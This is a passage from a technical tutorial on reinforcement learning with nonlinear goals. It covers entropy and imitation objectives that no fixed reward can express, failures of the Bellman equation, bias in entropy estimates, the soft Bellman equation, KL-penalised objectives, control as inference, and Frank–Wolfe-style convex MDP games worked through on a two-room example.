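| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 0.637 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Giving a1 and a2 different rewards doesn't help, because the expected reward is still a weighted sum of the action probabilities. Maximising the entropy of the action doesn't achieve the goal either, because it gives each action a probability of one third.

The lemma establishes only that some goals in some environments have no equivalent reward. For imitation, whether one exists can depend on the expert. Squared distance to the expert's frequencies, d_E, is zero only at d_E, so they are the only optimum if the agent can reproduce them. A deterministic expert's frequencies are a corner of the polytope, and every corner is the only optimum for some fixed reward, so an equivalent reward exists. But if an expert driver takes the motorway on 70% of days and a back road on the rest, the frequencies are not a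 corner. Any fixed reward that makes them optimal also makes some corner optimal, such as taking the motorway every day.

An equivalent reward may not exist even when a deterministic policy is optimal. For example, an agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring of three rooms, and its goal is to maximise the entropy of its long-run room frequencies. Always going clockwise and always going anticlockwise are both optimal, each with an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.099. But any fixed reward that makes both circuits optimal also makes it optimal to go back and forth between two rooms, as with the robot that should go round a block in either direction. The agent then never visits the third room, so the entropy is only ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

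### Allowing the best policy without singling it out

With equal rewards in the two-room example, the even split is among the best policies, but always going to Y is just as good, so maximizing reward doesn't guarantee the even split.

For any smooth concave goal, the best visit frequencies d* also maximise some fixed reward, possibly tied with others. That reward is the gradient of the goal at d*. If another achievable set of frequencies earned more under this reward, moving a short way from d* towards it would improve the goal, which is impossible because d* is already best. For entropy, the gradient is −ln d(s) − 1, which is −0.307 for both rooms at the even split, so the rewards are again equal.

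Zahavy and colleagues therefore warn that finding the best such reward and then solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem doesn't, in general, recover the best policy. The designer would also have to know d* to compute the reward. Zahavy and colleagues' method instead keeps changing the reward during training.

Equal rewards allow the even split but don't single it out, which matters in practice. Training gives an agent that always chooses room Y no incentive to move towards the even split. If an estimation error makes room Y look worth 1.001 instead of 1, the best policy for the estimated rewards always chooses Y. Equal rewards also fail the stricter standard that a reward must rank all policies correctly, because they rank every policy the same.

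A safety limit causes the same difficulty although everything in it is linear. Let room X be worth 1 and room Y be worth 4, and suppose the agent may enter Y in at most half of episodes. The best policy splits evenly and earns 2.5. The limit has cut the polytope and made a new corner, which no deterministic policy reaches. A designer might try to replace the limit with a fixed charge for entering Y:

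- A charge of 2.9 leaves Y worth 1.1, so the agent always goes there and breaks the limit.
- A charge of 3.1 leaves Y worth 0.9, so the agent always goes to X and earns only 1.
- A charge of exactly 3 makes every policy equally good.

Mutti and colleagues group linear constraints with plain reward in their table, but they sort goals by whether a goal's value depends on the number of episodes, not by whether a fixed reward can replace it.

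*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) studies a safety control task in which the goal is to maximise the probability of reaching a target without entering forbidden states. It shows that the best policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state can have a success probability lower than that of the best policy overall by a margin arbitrarily close to 1. The proposed method turns the task into an MDP with a constraint, solves a linear programme, and uses a lottery to carry out the result.

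### Why the Bellman equation fails

Entropy looks rather like an expected reward:

H(d) = Σ d(s) × [−ln d(s)]

Each visit to s is in effect worth −ln d(s), which depends on the policy. A visit to room Y is worth 1.099 when Y gets a third of visits, 0.693 when it gets half, and 0 when it gets all of them. The Bellman equation requires one number for the value of going to Y, but no single number is correct for every policy.

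Suppose a learner starts by choosing uniformly among the three actions, so that X is worth 0.405 and Y is worth 1.099. If it treats these numbers as fixed rewards, it switches to always choosing Y. Now Y is worth 0 and X, which it never visits, is worth infinitely much, so it switches to always choosing X. It keeps alternating between these two policies, which both have zero entropy, and never settles on the even split. Lin and colleagues avoid infinite values by adding a small constant τ to each frequency inside the entropy formula, but this doesn't stop the alternation.

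The Bellman equation still works for evaluating a fixed policy, because the rewards defined by that policy are constant. It fails when we use it to choose between actions, because the comparison assumes the rewards stay the same whichever action the agent takes.

These goals also conflict with the Bellman equation, which implies that the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from there onwards. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two halls. The first leads only to room X, and the second has doors to rooms X and Y. To split its visits evenly between the rooms, the agent should always choose Y in the second hall. If the first hall led only to Y instead, the agent should always choose X in the second hall, although nothing there has changed and the agent can't get from one hall to the other. The best action in the second hall therefore depends on what happens in episodes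 where the coin sends the agent to the first.

*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) therefore abandons dynamic programming and adjusts the policy directly. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the lack of an equivalent fixed reward affects fewer methods than it seems to. Q-learning needs modification because it relies on the Bellman equation for the best policy. But many widely used deep learning methods make only small improvements to the current policy, which require only the goal's gradient at that policy. The argument is plausible for smooth goals, although they tested it on only one task, on a five-by-five grid.

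Entropy and matching goals can also require a randomised policy. Suppose an agent can reach any of ten rooms from its starting point and the episode ends on arrival. The entropy over rooms is zero under every deterministic policy, but ln 10 ≈ 2.303 if the agent chooses evenly. Considering only deterministic policies is safe with a fixed reward, but here it would exclude every good policy. The agent still doesn't need memory, since a stationary randomised policy can produce any achievable discounted visit frequencies.

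Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, point out that convex goals are convex in the visit frequencies even though they usually aren't convex in the policy. If the transition probabilities are known, one can find the best frequencies by convex optimisation and convert them into a policy. If not, a program can follow the gradient in the policy. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this can stop only at a global optimum. One condition is that any change in the policy must change the visit frequencies by a large enough amount. This condition fails if the policy never visits some state, because changing the action there doesn't affect the frequencies.

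### Entropy from a few samples is biased

The return of one episode is an unbiased estimate of expected return, but entropy has no such estimate. The obvious way to estimate entropy, called the plug-in estimate, is to run some episodes, count the visits to each room, and put each room's share of the visits into the entropy formula.

Suppose the agent really does split evenly, so the true entropy is 0.693. After one episode, the observed shares are 1 and 0, and the estimate is 0. After two episodes, the agent has visited the same room twice with probability 1/2, which gives an estimate of 0, and both rooms with probability 1/2, which gives 0.693. The average estimate is

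0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347

which is half the true value. The average rises to 0.541 with four episodes and 0.640 with ten.

The reason is Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a concave function's values is at most the function's value at the average. Mutti and colleagues use it to show that the value of a nonlinear goal, unlike expected reward, can change with the number of episodes. Averaging many two-episode estimates doesn't remove the bias, because their average settles at 0.347, but pooling all the episodes before computing the entropy reduces it.

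With K possible states and n independent samples, where n is much larger than K, the entropy estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n). For 1,000 equally likely states and 10,000 samples, that is about 0.05 nats. The error also depends on the policy. It lowers the score of the even split but not that of the worst policy, always going to Y, whose true and estimated entropy are both 0. If entropy is estimated from one episode at a time, every policy in the two-room example scores 0, so the learner can't use the scores to compare policies.

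Matching goals have the opposite bias. If an expert splits evenly and the agent imitates it perfectly, the true KL divergence is 0, but the estimate from one episode is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.693. The one-episode estimate of the squared distance is also too large, at (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.5 instead of 0.

Squared distance can easily be estimated without bias by using pairs of episodes. Its only nonlinear part is the sum of the squared frequencies, which in this example is the probability that two independent episodes end in the same room, so checking whether pairs match gives an unbiased estimate. No fixed number of episodes can do the same for entropy, because the average of any formula applied to the results of n episodes is a polynomial in y of degree at most n, and entropy is not a polynomial. A designer who can accept either measure of evenness therefore has a practical reason to prefer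 the sum of squares.

### Making the distribution part of the state

Earlier, adding memory to the state made it possible to express the coffee robot's task as a fixed reward. One might object that the same change works for entropy, so Lemma 1 only shows that the designer chose the wrong states.

Mutti and colleagues build a larger MDP in which each state is the complete record of the episode so far. The reward is zero until the final step, when it equals the goal's value for the frequencies observed in that episode. This reward is fixed on the larger state, so ordinary dynamic programming can solve the larger MDP. However, it has more than |S| to the power T states for episodes of T steps, which is over 10²⁰ for ten original states and twenty steps. Its objective is also different, because it uses the average entropy of single episodes instead of the entropy of the average frequencies. In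 the two-room example, every episode ends in exactly one room, so all policies score 0.

To recover the original goal, the state has to contain the distribution itself. Researchers have worked out how to do this in mean-field control, which studies large populations of identical agents whose rewards can depend on where the whole population is. We can treat many episodes of one agent as a population of agents that each run one episode. *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which dynamic programming fails with the wrong value function, then makes dynamic programming work by replacing states and actions with probability distributions over them. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) proves a continuous-time counterpart.

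*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the enlarged problem for finitely many states. The new state is a distribution over the old states, and the new action is an entire policy for one step, giving action probabilities for each old state. In the two-room example, all the probability begins in the start state. An action is a set of probabilities (p₁, p₂, p₃) for a1, a2 and a3, and it leads with certainty to the distribution (p₁ + p₂, p₃) over the two rooms. The entropy of that distribution is a fixed reward in the enlarged problem, and the deterministic choice (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) is optimal. For longer tasks, where the goal is the entropy of visits over the whole episode, the enlarged state must also include a running total of past frequencies.

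The objection is therefore correct about what rewards can express. Lemma 1 claims only that a fixed reward on the original state-action pairs cannot express entropy. But the construction loses most of what made fixed rewards useful. A table for ten ordinary states needs ten rows, whereas there are 92,378 distributions over those states if we round every probability to the nearest tenth, and about 4 trillion if we round to the nearest hundredth. The agent also still has to choose at random to follow (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

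Learning from single episodes is also harder, because one run of the enlarged problem corresponds to a batch of ordinary episodes, and its reward is an entropy that the learner has to estimate with the bias described above. These problems matter less when the learner can observe the whole distribution directly. For example, a taxi company knows where all its cars are and can use their distribution across the city as the state. A single robot knows only which room it is in, so it would need an accurate model of the building or many runs to work out the state of the enlarged problem.

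## Which information terms can be added up step by step

Dynamic programming can handle an information term if the goal splits into one term per step, each depending only on the current state and the action probabilities there. The entropy of the agent's actions splits this way, so a slightly modified Bellman equation finds the best policy exactly, even though no fixed reward is equivalent to that entropy. The entropy of the rooms an agent visits also has no equivalent fixed reward, but it doesn't split this way, and the Bellman equation can't handle it.

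### Splitting up the entropy of a trajectory

The chain rule for entropy does the splitting. The uncertainty about two variables together equals the uncertainty about the first, plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once one knows the first:

H(Y, Z) = H(Y) + H(Z|Y)

A trajectory is a list of such variables: the starting state, the first action, the next state and so on. In an MDP each action depends only on the current state, and each new state only on the last state and action. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

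H(trajectory) = H(ρ) + Σₜ E[H(π(·|sₜ))] + Σₜ E[H(P(·|sₜ, aₜ))]

The three parts are the entropies of the starting state, of the agent's choices and of the environment's responses. Suppose the agent that faces two doors in a row goes through each with probability 1/2. The first choice contributes 0.693 nats. The agent reaches the second door half the time, so the second choice contributes half as much, 0.347 nats, for a total of 1.040. The three possible episodes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and computing the entropy directly from these also gives 1.040 nats.

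The starting term is the same for every policy. The environment's term is a fixed reward, because H(P(·|s, a)) is constant for each state-action pair. Only the action term is nonlinear. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) uses this split to maximise trajectory entropy with a Bellman equation in which the reward is the entropy of the next state. An agent with this goal prefers unpredictable surroundings, so it earns more reward from playing a slot machine than from flipping a light switch. If the environment is deterministic, only action entropy remains, so choosing actions uniformly at random is optimal in the paper's setting, where episodes have a fixed length and every state has the same actions.

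If paths have no fixed length, an agent might keep making random choices forever, in which case the total entropy would have no upper limit. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) shows that, as long as the maximum is finite, the policy that maximises the entropy of the MDP also maximises the entropy of its paths.

### Splitting up the divergence between two policies

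Developers often want a trained policy to stay close to a reference policy π₀, a fixed policy that they already trust. The natural measure is the KL divergence between the trajectories of the two policies. Both act in the same environment, so the probabilities of the starting state and of every transition appear in both trajectory probabilities and cancel in their ratio:

ln [p(τ)/p₀(τ)] = Σₜ ln [π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ)]

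Averaging over the trajectories of the new policy gives

KL(p‖p₀) = Σₜ E[KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ))]

Suppose the reference policy goes through each of the two doors with probability 0.5 and the new policy with probability 0.9. The divergence at each door is 0.368 nats, as for the biased coin earlier. The new policy reaches the second door in 90% of episodes, so the total is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.699 nats. Computing the term for a state requires only the two policies' action probabilities there, not knowledge of how the environment works.

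The divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy π₀ is the sum over states of d(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π₀(·|s)), where d(s) is how often π visits state s. A state that only π₀ visits therefore adds nothing. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) prove in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that this sum is a convex function of the visit frequencies. The divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies is a different quantity and is not a sum of this form.

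### The soft Bellman equation

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds α times the entropy of the action probabilities to the reward at every step. The constant α, called the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up for a nat of entropy. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) derives the best policy by working backwards from the last step.

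Suppose the agent is in state s and already knows the value Q(s, a) of each action. It must choose probabilities that maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s)]

Let Z(s) = Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α), and define the policy π\*(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α)/Z(s). Taking logarithms of this definition gives Q(s, a) = α ln π\*(a|s) + α ln Z(s). Substituting that into the sum turns it into

α ln Z(s) − α KL(π(·|s)‖π\*(·|s))

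The agent can't change the first part. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best choice and the value of the state is

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

One step earlier, the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average of V over the next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

These last two lines are the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in replacing the largest action value with a smooth maximum, which exceeds the largest by at most α times the logarithm of the number of actions. In the two-room example with room X worth 1, room Y worth 4 and α = 1, the start state has value ln(e + e + e⁴) = 4.095, and the agent chooses a3 with probability 0.909. That probability falls to 0.403 when α = 10 and approaches 1 as α approaches zero.

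Solving the equation is no harder than before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, notes that when evaluating a policy, each soft update shrinks the largest error by the factor γ, as the standard update does. However, *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) points out that the best policy is random for every positive α. It is also the only best policy in the states it reaches, so by the argument behind Lemma 1, no fixed reward on its own has the same optimum.

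The soft equation also makes the agent plan for future choices. Suppose there is no reward, α = 1, and the agent must first choose between a corridor with one exit and a hall with four. The corridor has value ln 1 = 0 and the hall has value ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so the agent picks the hall with probability 4/5. All five routes are then equally likely, with an entropy of ln 5 ≈ 1.609.

Two popular shortcuts lack this foresight. An entropy bonus makes the policy more random in the states it visits but, as Levine explains, doesn't steer it towards states where it will have more choice. Boltzmann exploration chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α) but computes Q with the ordinary maximum. Either method would pick the corridor and the hall equally often, for a total entropy of only 1.386. Neu and colleagues also argue that a widely used policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus may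 never settle on a fixed policy. Levine adds that the full objective is easier to program, because it only requires subtracting the log-probability of each chosen action from its reward.

In theory, smoothness also makes learning faster. An error of size e in the estimated Q values can lower an ordinary learner's performance by an amount proportional to e, but a soft learner's only in proportion to e². Tiapkin and colleagues use this to prove that the number of episodes needed for an error ε grows like 1/ε for entropy-regularised problems, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary reward maximisation. But their bound has a large multiplier. For ten states and ten steps, with α = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, it beats the ordinary rate only when ε is below about 10⁻⁸. The result is therefore interesting mainly as a proof that the two problems differ in difficulty.

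### Why action entropy works and state entropy doesn't

Both entropies are nonlinear and concave in the visit frequencies, so the shape of the function can't explain why only one of them fits the Bellman equation. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, put them side by side in one policy-dependent reward:

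r(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) − β ln d(s)

The second term depends only on what the agent does in s, while the third depends on how often the agent reaches s, and hence on its choices in other states.

Suppose an agent spends 10% of its time in a state where it chooses evenly between two actions. This state adds 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069 to the average action entropy. If the agent spent 20% of its time there, the state would add twice as much, because each visit contributes 0.693 regardless of how many there are. The same change raises the state's contribution to state entropy from 0.230 to only 0.322, because each visit contributes less as visits become more common.

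We can also treat the whole set of action probabilities in a state as a single action. Its reward is the average reward under those probabilities plus α times their entropy, which is a fixed number for each state and set of probabilities. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with more actions. State entropy needed a much larger change, in which the new state was a distribution over all the old states.

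In the earlier example, a fair coin sends the agent to one of two halls. When the goal was an even split between rooms, the best choice in the second hall depended on where the first hall led. If the agent instead maximises action entropy, it chooses each of the second hall's two doors with equal probability, wherever the first hall leads.

Action entropy is also easy to estimate. The agent knows the probability it gave to each action it took, so the sum of −ln π(a|s) over one episode is an unbiased estimate. Under the uniform policy in the two-room example, the estimate is ln 3 = 1.099 in every episode. Under the probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, it is 1.386 or 0.693 equally often, which averages to the true entropy, 1.040. Estimating room entropy the same way would require −ln d(s), which the agent doesn't know and has to estimate from many episodes, with the bias described earlier.

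State entropy can still be optimised. If the transition probabilities are known, Grytskyy and colleagues can find the best policy for any mixture of the two entropies by minimising a single convex function. But that function combines the values of all states inside one logarithm, whereas the soft Bellman equation is written separately for each state and involves only that state's actions and the states they lead to. Neu and colleagues likewise find that the entropy of actions given the state leads to equations like Bellman's, while the joint entropy of states and actions does not.

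Some penalties are calculated at each step but depend on the agent's behaviour elsewhere. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) penalises the KL divergence from the agent's own average action probabilities. When behaviour changes anywhere, that average changes, and so does the reward for each step.

### Action entropy and room entropy compared

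Maximising action entropy can leave coverage of the rooms uneven, as the two-room example shows. A designer who wants even coverage may still choose it because it is easier.

| Probabilities of a1, a2, a3 | Action entropy | Room entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.637 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.040 | 0.693 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The uniform policy has the highest action entropy but doesn't cover the rooms evenly. The last two policies are equally random in their actions, yet one covers the rooms perfectly and the other never sees room Y. The chain rule accounts for the difference, because the room follows from the action:

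action entropy = room entropy + entropy of the action given the room

For the uniform policy this is 0.637 + (2/3) × 0.693 = 1.099. The last term rewards the agent for varying between a1 and a2, although the choice between them doesn't affect where it ends up.

Over longer tasks, a policy can reach the maximum on one goal and the minimum on the other. An agent that always walks clockwise round the ring of three rooms maximises the entropy of long-run room frequencies, at ln 3, but has zero action entropy. Moving at random maximises action entropy but explores slowly, because the agent keeps retracing its steps. On a line of 31 rooms, an agent that starts in the middle and moves left or right at random reaches either end within 20 steps in fewer than one episode in a thousand. Tiapkin and colleagues compared the two goals on a chain with 31 states, two actions, 20 steps and a 10% chance of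 moving the wrong way. The policy with the highest trajectory entropy spread its visits less evenly than the one with the highest visitation entropy.

In a deterministic environment, the entropies of trajectories and outcomes agree if exactly one route leads to each outcome. This holds for text generation when the outcome is the complete sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model adds one at a time. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to write the loss for a whole response as a sum over its tokens. If the goal concerns a feature of the text, such as the share of stories with a happy ending, the two entropies can differ, as in the rooms example, because many different texts share the feature.

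### Reward with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

The soft Bellman derivation needs only a small change when the designer penalises departures from a reference policy. In a task with a single decision, the objective is

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Define the target distribution

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z, with Z = Σₐ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β ln [π\*(a)/π₀(a)] + β ln Z. When we put this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

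J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Since β ln Z is the same for every policy, maximising J is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence to π\*. The best policy is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. An action the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however large its reward.

In the two-room example, let the reference policy be uniform, the reward 1 for room Y and 0 for room X, and β = 1. The three actions have weights 1, 1 and e, so a3 has probability 2.718/4.718 = 0.576 and the other two have 0.212 each. This policy scores J = 0.453. The reference policy scores 0.333, and always going to Y scores 1 − ln 3 = −0.099, so an agent that ignores the penalty and always goes to Y scores lower than the untrained reference policy.

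For tasks with several steps, the action values of the soft Bellman equation take the place of the rewards. In *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019), which sets β to 1, the best policy is

π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where V(s) is the logarithm of the average of exp(Q(s, a)) under the reference policy.

A fixed reward combined with this penalty can make a policy that splits visits evenly between the rooms the only optimum, which no fixed reward can do alone. If room Y is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.693, β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, the three actions have weights 1, 1 and 2, so the only best policy is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). More generally, a reward of β ln [π̂(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] makes any chosen policy π̂ the only optimum, provided both policies give every action a positive probability. But the designer must already know π̂ to compute this reward, which in the two-room example means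 knowing that two of the three actions lead to X.

The exponential form also depends on the direction of the divergence. Huang and colleagues prove that if the penalty is β KL(π₀‖π) instead, the best policy is βπ₀(a)/(λ − r(a)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-room example with β = 1, the two formulas give a3 nearly the same probability, 0.576 and 0.577. With β = 0.1, less than 0.01% of episodes go to room X under the exponential formula, compared with 6.4% under the other.

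### Control as inference

Levine derives the same equations by treating decision making as a probability problem. He adds a yes-or-no variable at each step for whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability of a yes to exp(r(s, a)). This requires rewards of at most zero, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant. Given a yes at every step, Bayes' rule implies that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its total reward.

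One could do this by sampling, without training. In the two-room example, subtracting 1 from the rewards makes room Y worth 0 and room X worth −1. One could then run the uniform policy, keeping every episode that ends in Y and keeping each episode that ends in X with probability exp(−1) = 0.368. The share of kept episodes that end in Y is (1/3)/(1/3 + 0.368 × 2/3) = 0.576, which matches the penalised optimum with β = 1.

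When the environment is random, this procedure gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. Suppose a safe action always earns −2, while a gamble earns 0 or −10 with equal probability. The procedure keeps 13.5% of the safe episodes and 50% of the gambles, nearly all of which earned 0. The gamble then makes up 79% of what remains, although it earns −5 on average. Levine explains that the calculation in effect lets the agent influence the environment's random transitions as well as its own actions. He instead holds the transition probabilities at their true values and looks for the closest distribution that the agent can produce by changing only its policy. This restores the average over next states in the soft Bellman equation, and the resulting policy chooses the gamble with probability 0.047. Statisticians call this kind of restricted approximation variational inference.

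Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) apply the idea to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The pretrained model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. They observe that without the penalty, the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward were a perfect measure of quality.

This view is useful mainly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method for reaching it. Training with a penalty and discarding unwanted samples are then two ways of approximating the same target. When the results are poor, a developer can ask whether the target or the approximation was wrong.

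Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for training language models. They argue that reward without a divergence penalty makes the outputs collapse, while methods that minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well. This is a good argument against using a fixed reward alone. But J has the same optimum and gradient whether optimising it is called reinforcement learning or divergence minimisation, so the disagreement is about whether a reward that includes −β ln π(a|s), and therefore changes with the policy, still counts as a reward.

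The inference view also doesn't resolve the practical difficulties. If the reward is a poor measure of what people want, so is the target, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how large β should be. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account gives little guidance on such settings. The formula also describes only the end point of training with an explicit penalty. Developers may instead stop training once the divergence reaches a threshold, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the mathematical result carries over to that case. When training stops early, the policy can have the same divergence from the reference as π\* and still differ from π\*.

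*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) objects to Levine's version on other grounds. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to control a system it doesn't yet know, but the soft Bellman equation takes only estimated values as input. If their estimates are equal, an agent that has tried two actions a thousand times each will randomise in exactly the same way as one that has never tried either, although only the second has much to learn from trying them. To deal with this statistical problem, the paper reinterprets K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, as a modification of the inference approach.

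## Optimising with a reward that changes as the policy changes

The soft Bellman equation can't handle goals such as room entropy or matching an expert's visit frequencies. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can still pursue them if a second algorithm keeps recalculating the reward it learns from. At each stage of training, this reward, called a pseudo-reward, is the gradient of the goal at the current visit frequencies. It is accurate only near those frequencies, so it has to change as the policy changes.

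### Turning a convex goal into a game

At every x, a convex curve has the same height as the highest of its tangent lines. For the curve x², the tangent with slope λ is λx − λ²/4. At x = 3, the tangents with slopes 4, 6 and 8 have heights 8, 9 and 8, and the highest matches the curve's height, 3² = 9.

The amount subtracted, λ²/4, is the Fenchel conjugate of x². For a goal f(d) that depends on many visit frequencies, the slope becomes a list of numbers λ(s, a), one for each state-action pair. Writing λ·d for Σ λ(s, a) d(s, a), the conjugate is

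f\*(λ) = max over d of [λ·d − f(d)]

and if f is convex and continuous, the highest tangent gives f back:

f(d) = max over λ of [λ·d − f\*(λ)]

Minimising f therefore means solving

min over d, max over λ, of [λ·d − f\*(λ)]

This is a zero-sum game between two algorithms, called players. The policy player picks achievable visit frequencies d to make the bracket small, and the cost player picks λ to make it large. For any given λ, the term f\*(λ) is constant, so the policy player only has to minimise λ·d, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the fixed reward −λ.

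To maximise entropy, we minimise f(d) = Σ d(s) ln d(s), whose conjugate is Σ exp(λ(s) − 1). The cost player's best reply to d is λ(s) = 1 + ln d(s), so the reward is −λ(s) = −ln d(s) − 1, which is the gradient of the entropy.

The minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum and the maximum, so the cost player could choose first. In the two-room example, the best cost is 0.307 for each room, and the bracket equals 0.307 − 2 × exp(−0.693) = −0.693, the correct optimal value. But when the costs are equal, every split between the rooms earns the same reward, so the policy player has no reason to choose the even one. The players therefore have to take turns.

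### The algorithm and its guarantee

Zahavy and colleagues adapted the following procedure from Abernethy and Wang (2017). It is a meta-algorithm because the designer chooses an algorithm for each player.

1. Choose the number of rounds, K, and the algorithms for the two players.
2. In round k, the cost player takes the visit frequencies d₁, …, dₖ₋₁ of all earlier policies and outputs costs λₖ.
3. The policy player takes the reward −λₖ and outputs a policy with visit frequencies dₖ.
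4. After K rounds, return the average of the visit frequencies, d̄, and the average of the costs.

A player's average regret is how much worse its choices did, on average, than the best single choice repeated in every round. If the policy player's average regret is at most ε₁ and the cost player's is at most ε₂, then f(d̄) exceeds the lowest achievable value of f by at most ε₁ + ε₂.

The proof is short. Write L(d, λ) for the bracket in the game and d\* for the best visit frequencies.

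- f(d̄) is the largest value of L(d̄, λ) over all λ. Because λ·d is linear in d, L(d̄, λ) is the average of L(dₖ, λ) over the rounds. The cost player's actual choices did at most ε₂ worse than the best single λ, so f(d̄) is at most the average of L(dₖ, λₖ) plus ε₂.
- The policy player did at most ε₁ worse than it would have done by choosing d\* in every round. The average of L(dₖ, λₖ) is therefore at most the average of L(d\*, λₖ) plus ε₁.
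- No tangent lies above a convex curve, so L(d\*, λₖ) is at most f(d\*) in every round.

For many standard algorithms, average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The error then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The simplest cost player is "follow the leader", which picks the costs that would have done best against the average of all earlier policies. These costs are the gradient of f at that average. Online mirror descent instead limits how far the costs move from their previous values. The policy player can use best response, solving each round's reinforcement learning problem completely. Its regret is then never positive, because the current reward is set before it chooses a policy. Alternatively, it can save time by making only one policy update per round.

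Several methods that researchers developed separately turn out to be versions of this game, according to Zahavy and colleagues.

| Goal | Cost player | Policy player | Existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an expert, squared distance | follow the leader | best response | apprenticeship learning (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) |
| Match an expert, largest single difference | online mirror descent | best response | multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning |
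| Match an expert, KL divergence | follow the leader | reinforcement learning updates | generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) |
| Maximise entropy | follow the leader | best response | Hazan and colleagues (2019) |
| Reward with a safety limit | online mirror descent | reinforcement learning updates | constrained reinforcement learning |

The method in the last row solves the earlier safety-limit problem, in which the agent could enter room Y in at most half of episodes and no fixed penalty for entering it produced the best policy. The method raises the penalty a little after each policy that breaks the limit and lowers it a little after each one that stays below it. The penalty then hovers around 3, the agent switches between the rooms, and the average share of episodes in which it enters Y approaches one half. Zahavy and colleagues extend the method to any convex constraint,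 such as a minimum level of entropy.

### Frank–Wolfe in the two-room example

Combining follow the leader with best response gives the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from the 1950s for minimising a convex function over a polytope. Each round replaces the function with its tangent at the current point, finds the corner where the tangent is lowest, and moves part of the way there. In a convex MDP, the corners come from deterministic policies, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can find that corner. Hazan and colleagues used this method in 2019 to maximise the entropy of an agent's state visits.

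The table shows five policies from a run on the two-room example, starting with the uniform policy. The rewards are −ln d(s), where d is the average so far, without the constant −1, which is the same for both rooms.

| Policy | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Share of X, this policy | Share of X, average so far | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 1.099 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.637 |
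| 3 | 1.099 | 0.405 | 1 | 5/9 | 0.687 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.811 | 0 | 5/12 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.539 | 1 | 8/15 | 0.691 |

After the first policy, each new policy visits only one room. The learner in an earlier section also alternated between the rooms, but it based its reward on the latest policy alone and made no progress. Here the reward depends on the average, which is within 1/(3k) of one half after k policies. After 100 policies, the average's entropy is about 0.00002 below the maximum. This convergence is much faster than the general guarantee, which also covers harder problems.

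The latest policy never improves. A developer who saved only the final policy, as is usual in deep learning, would have an agent that always goes to room X and so has zero entropy. The method's result is the average, which can be put into practice in two ways.

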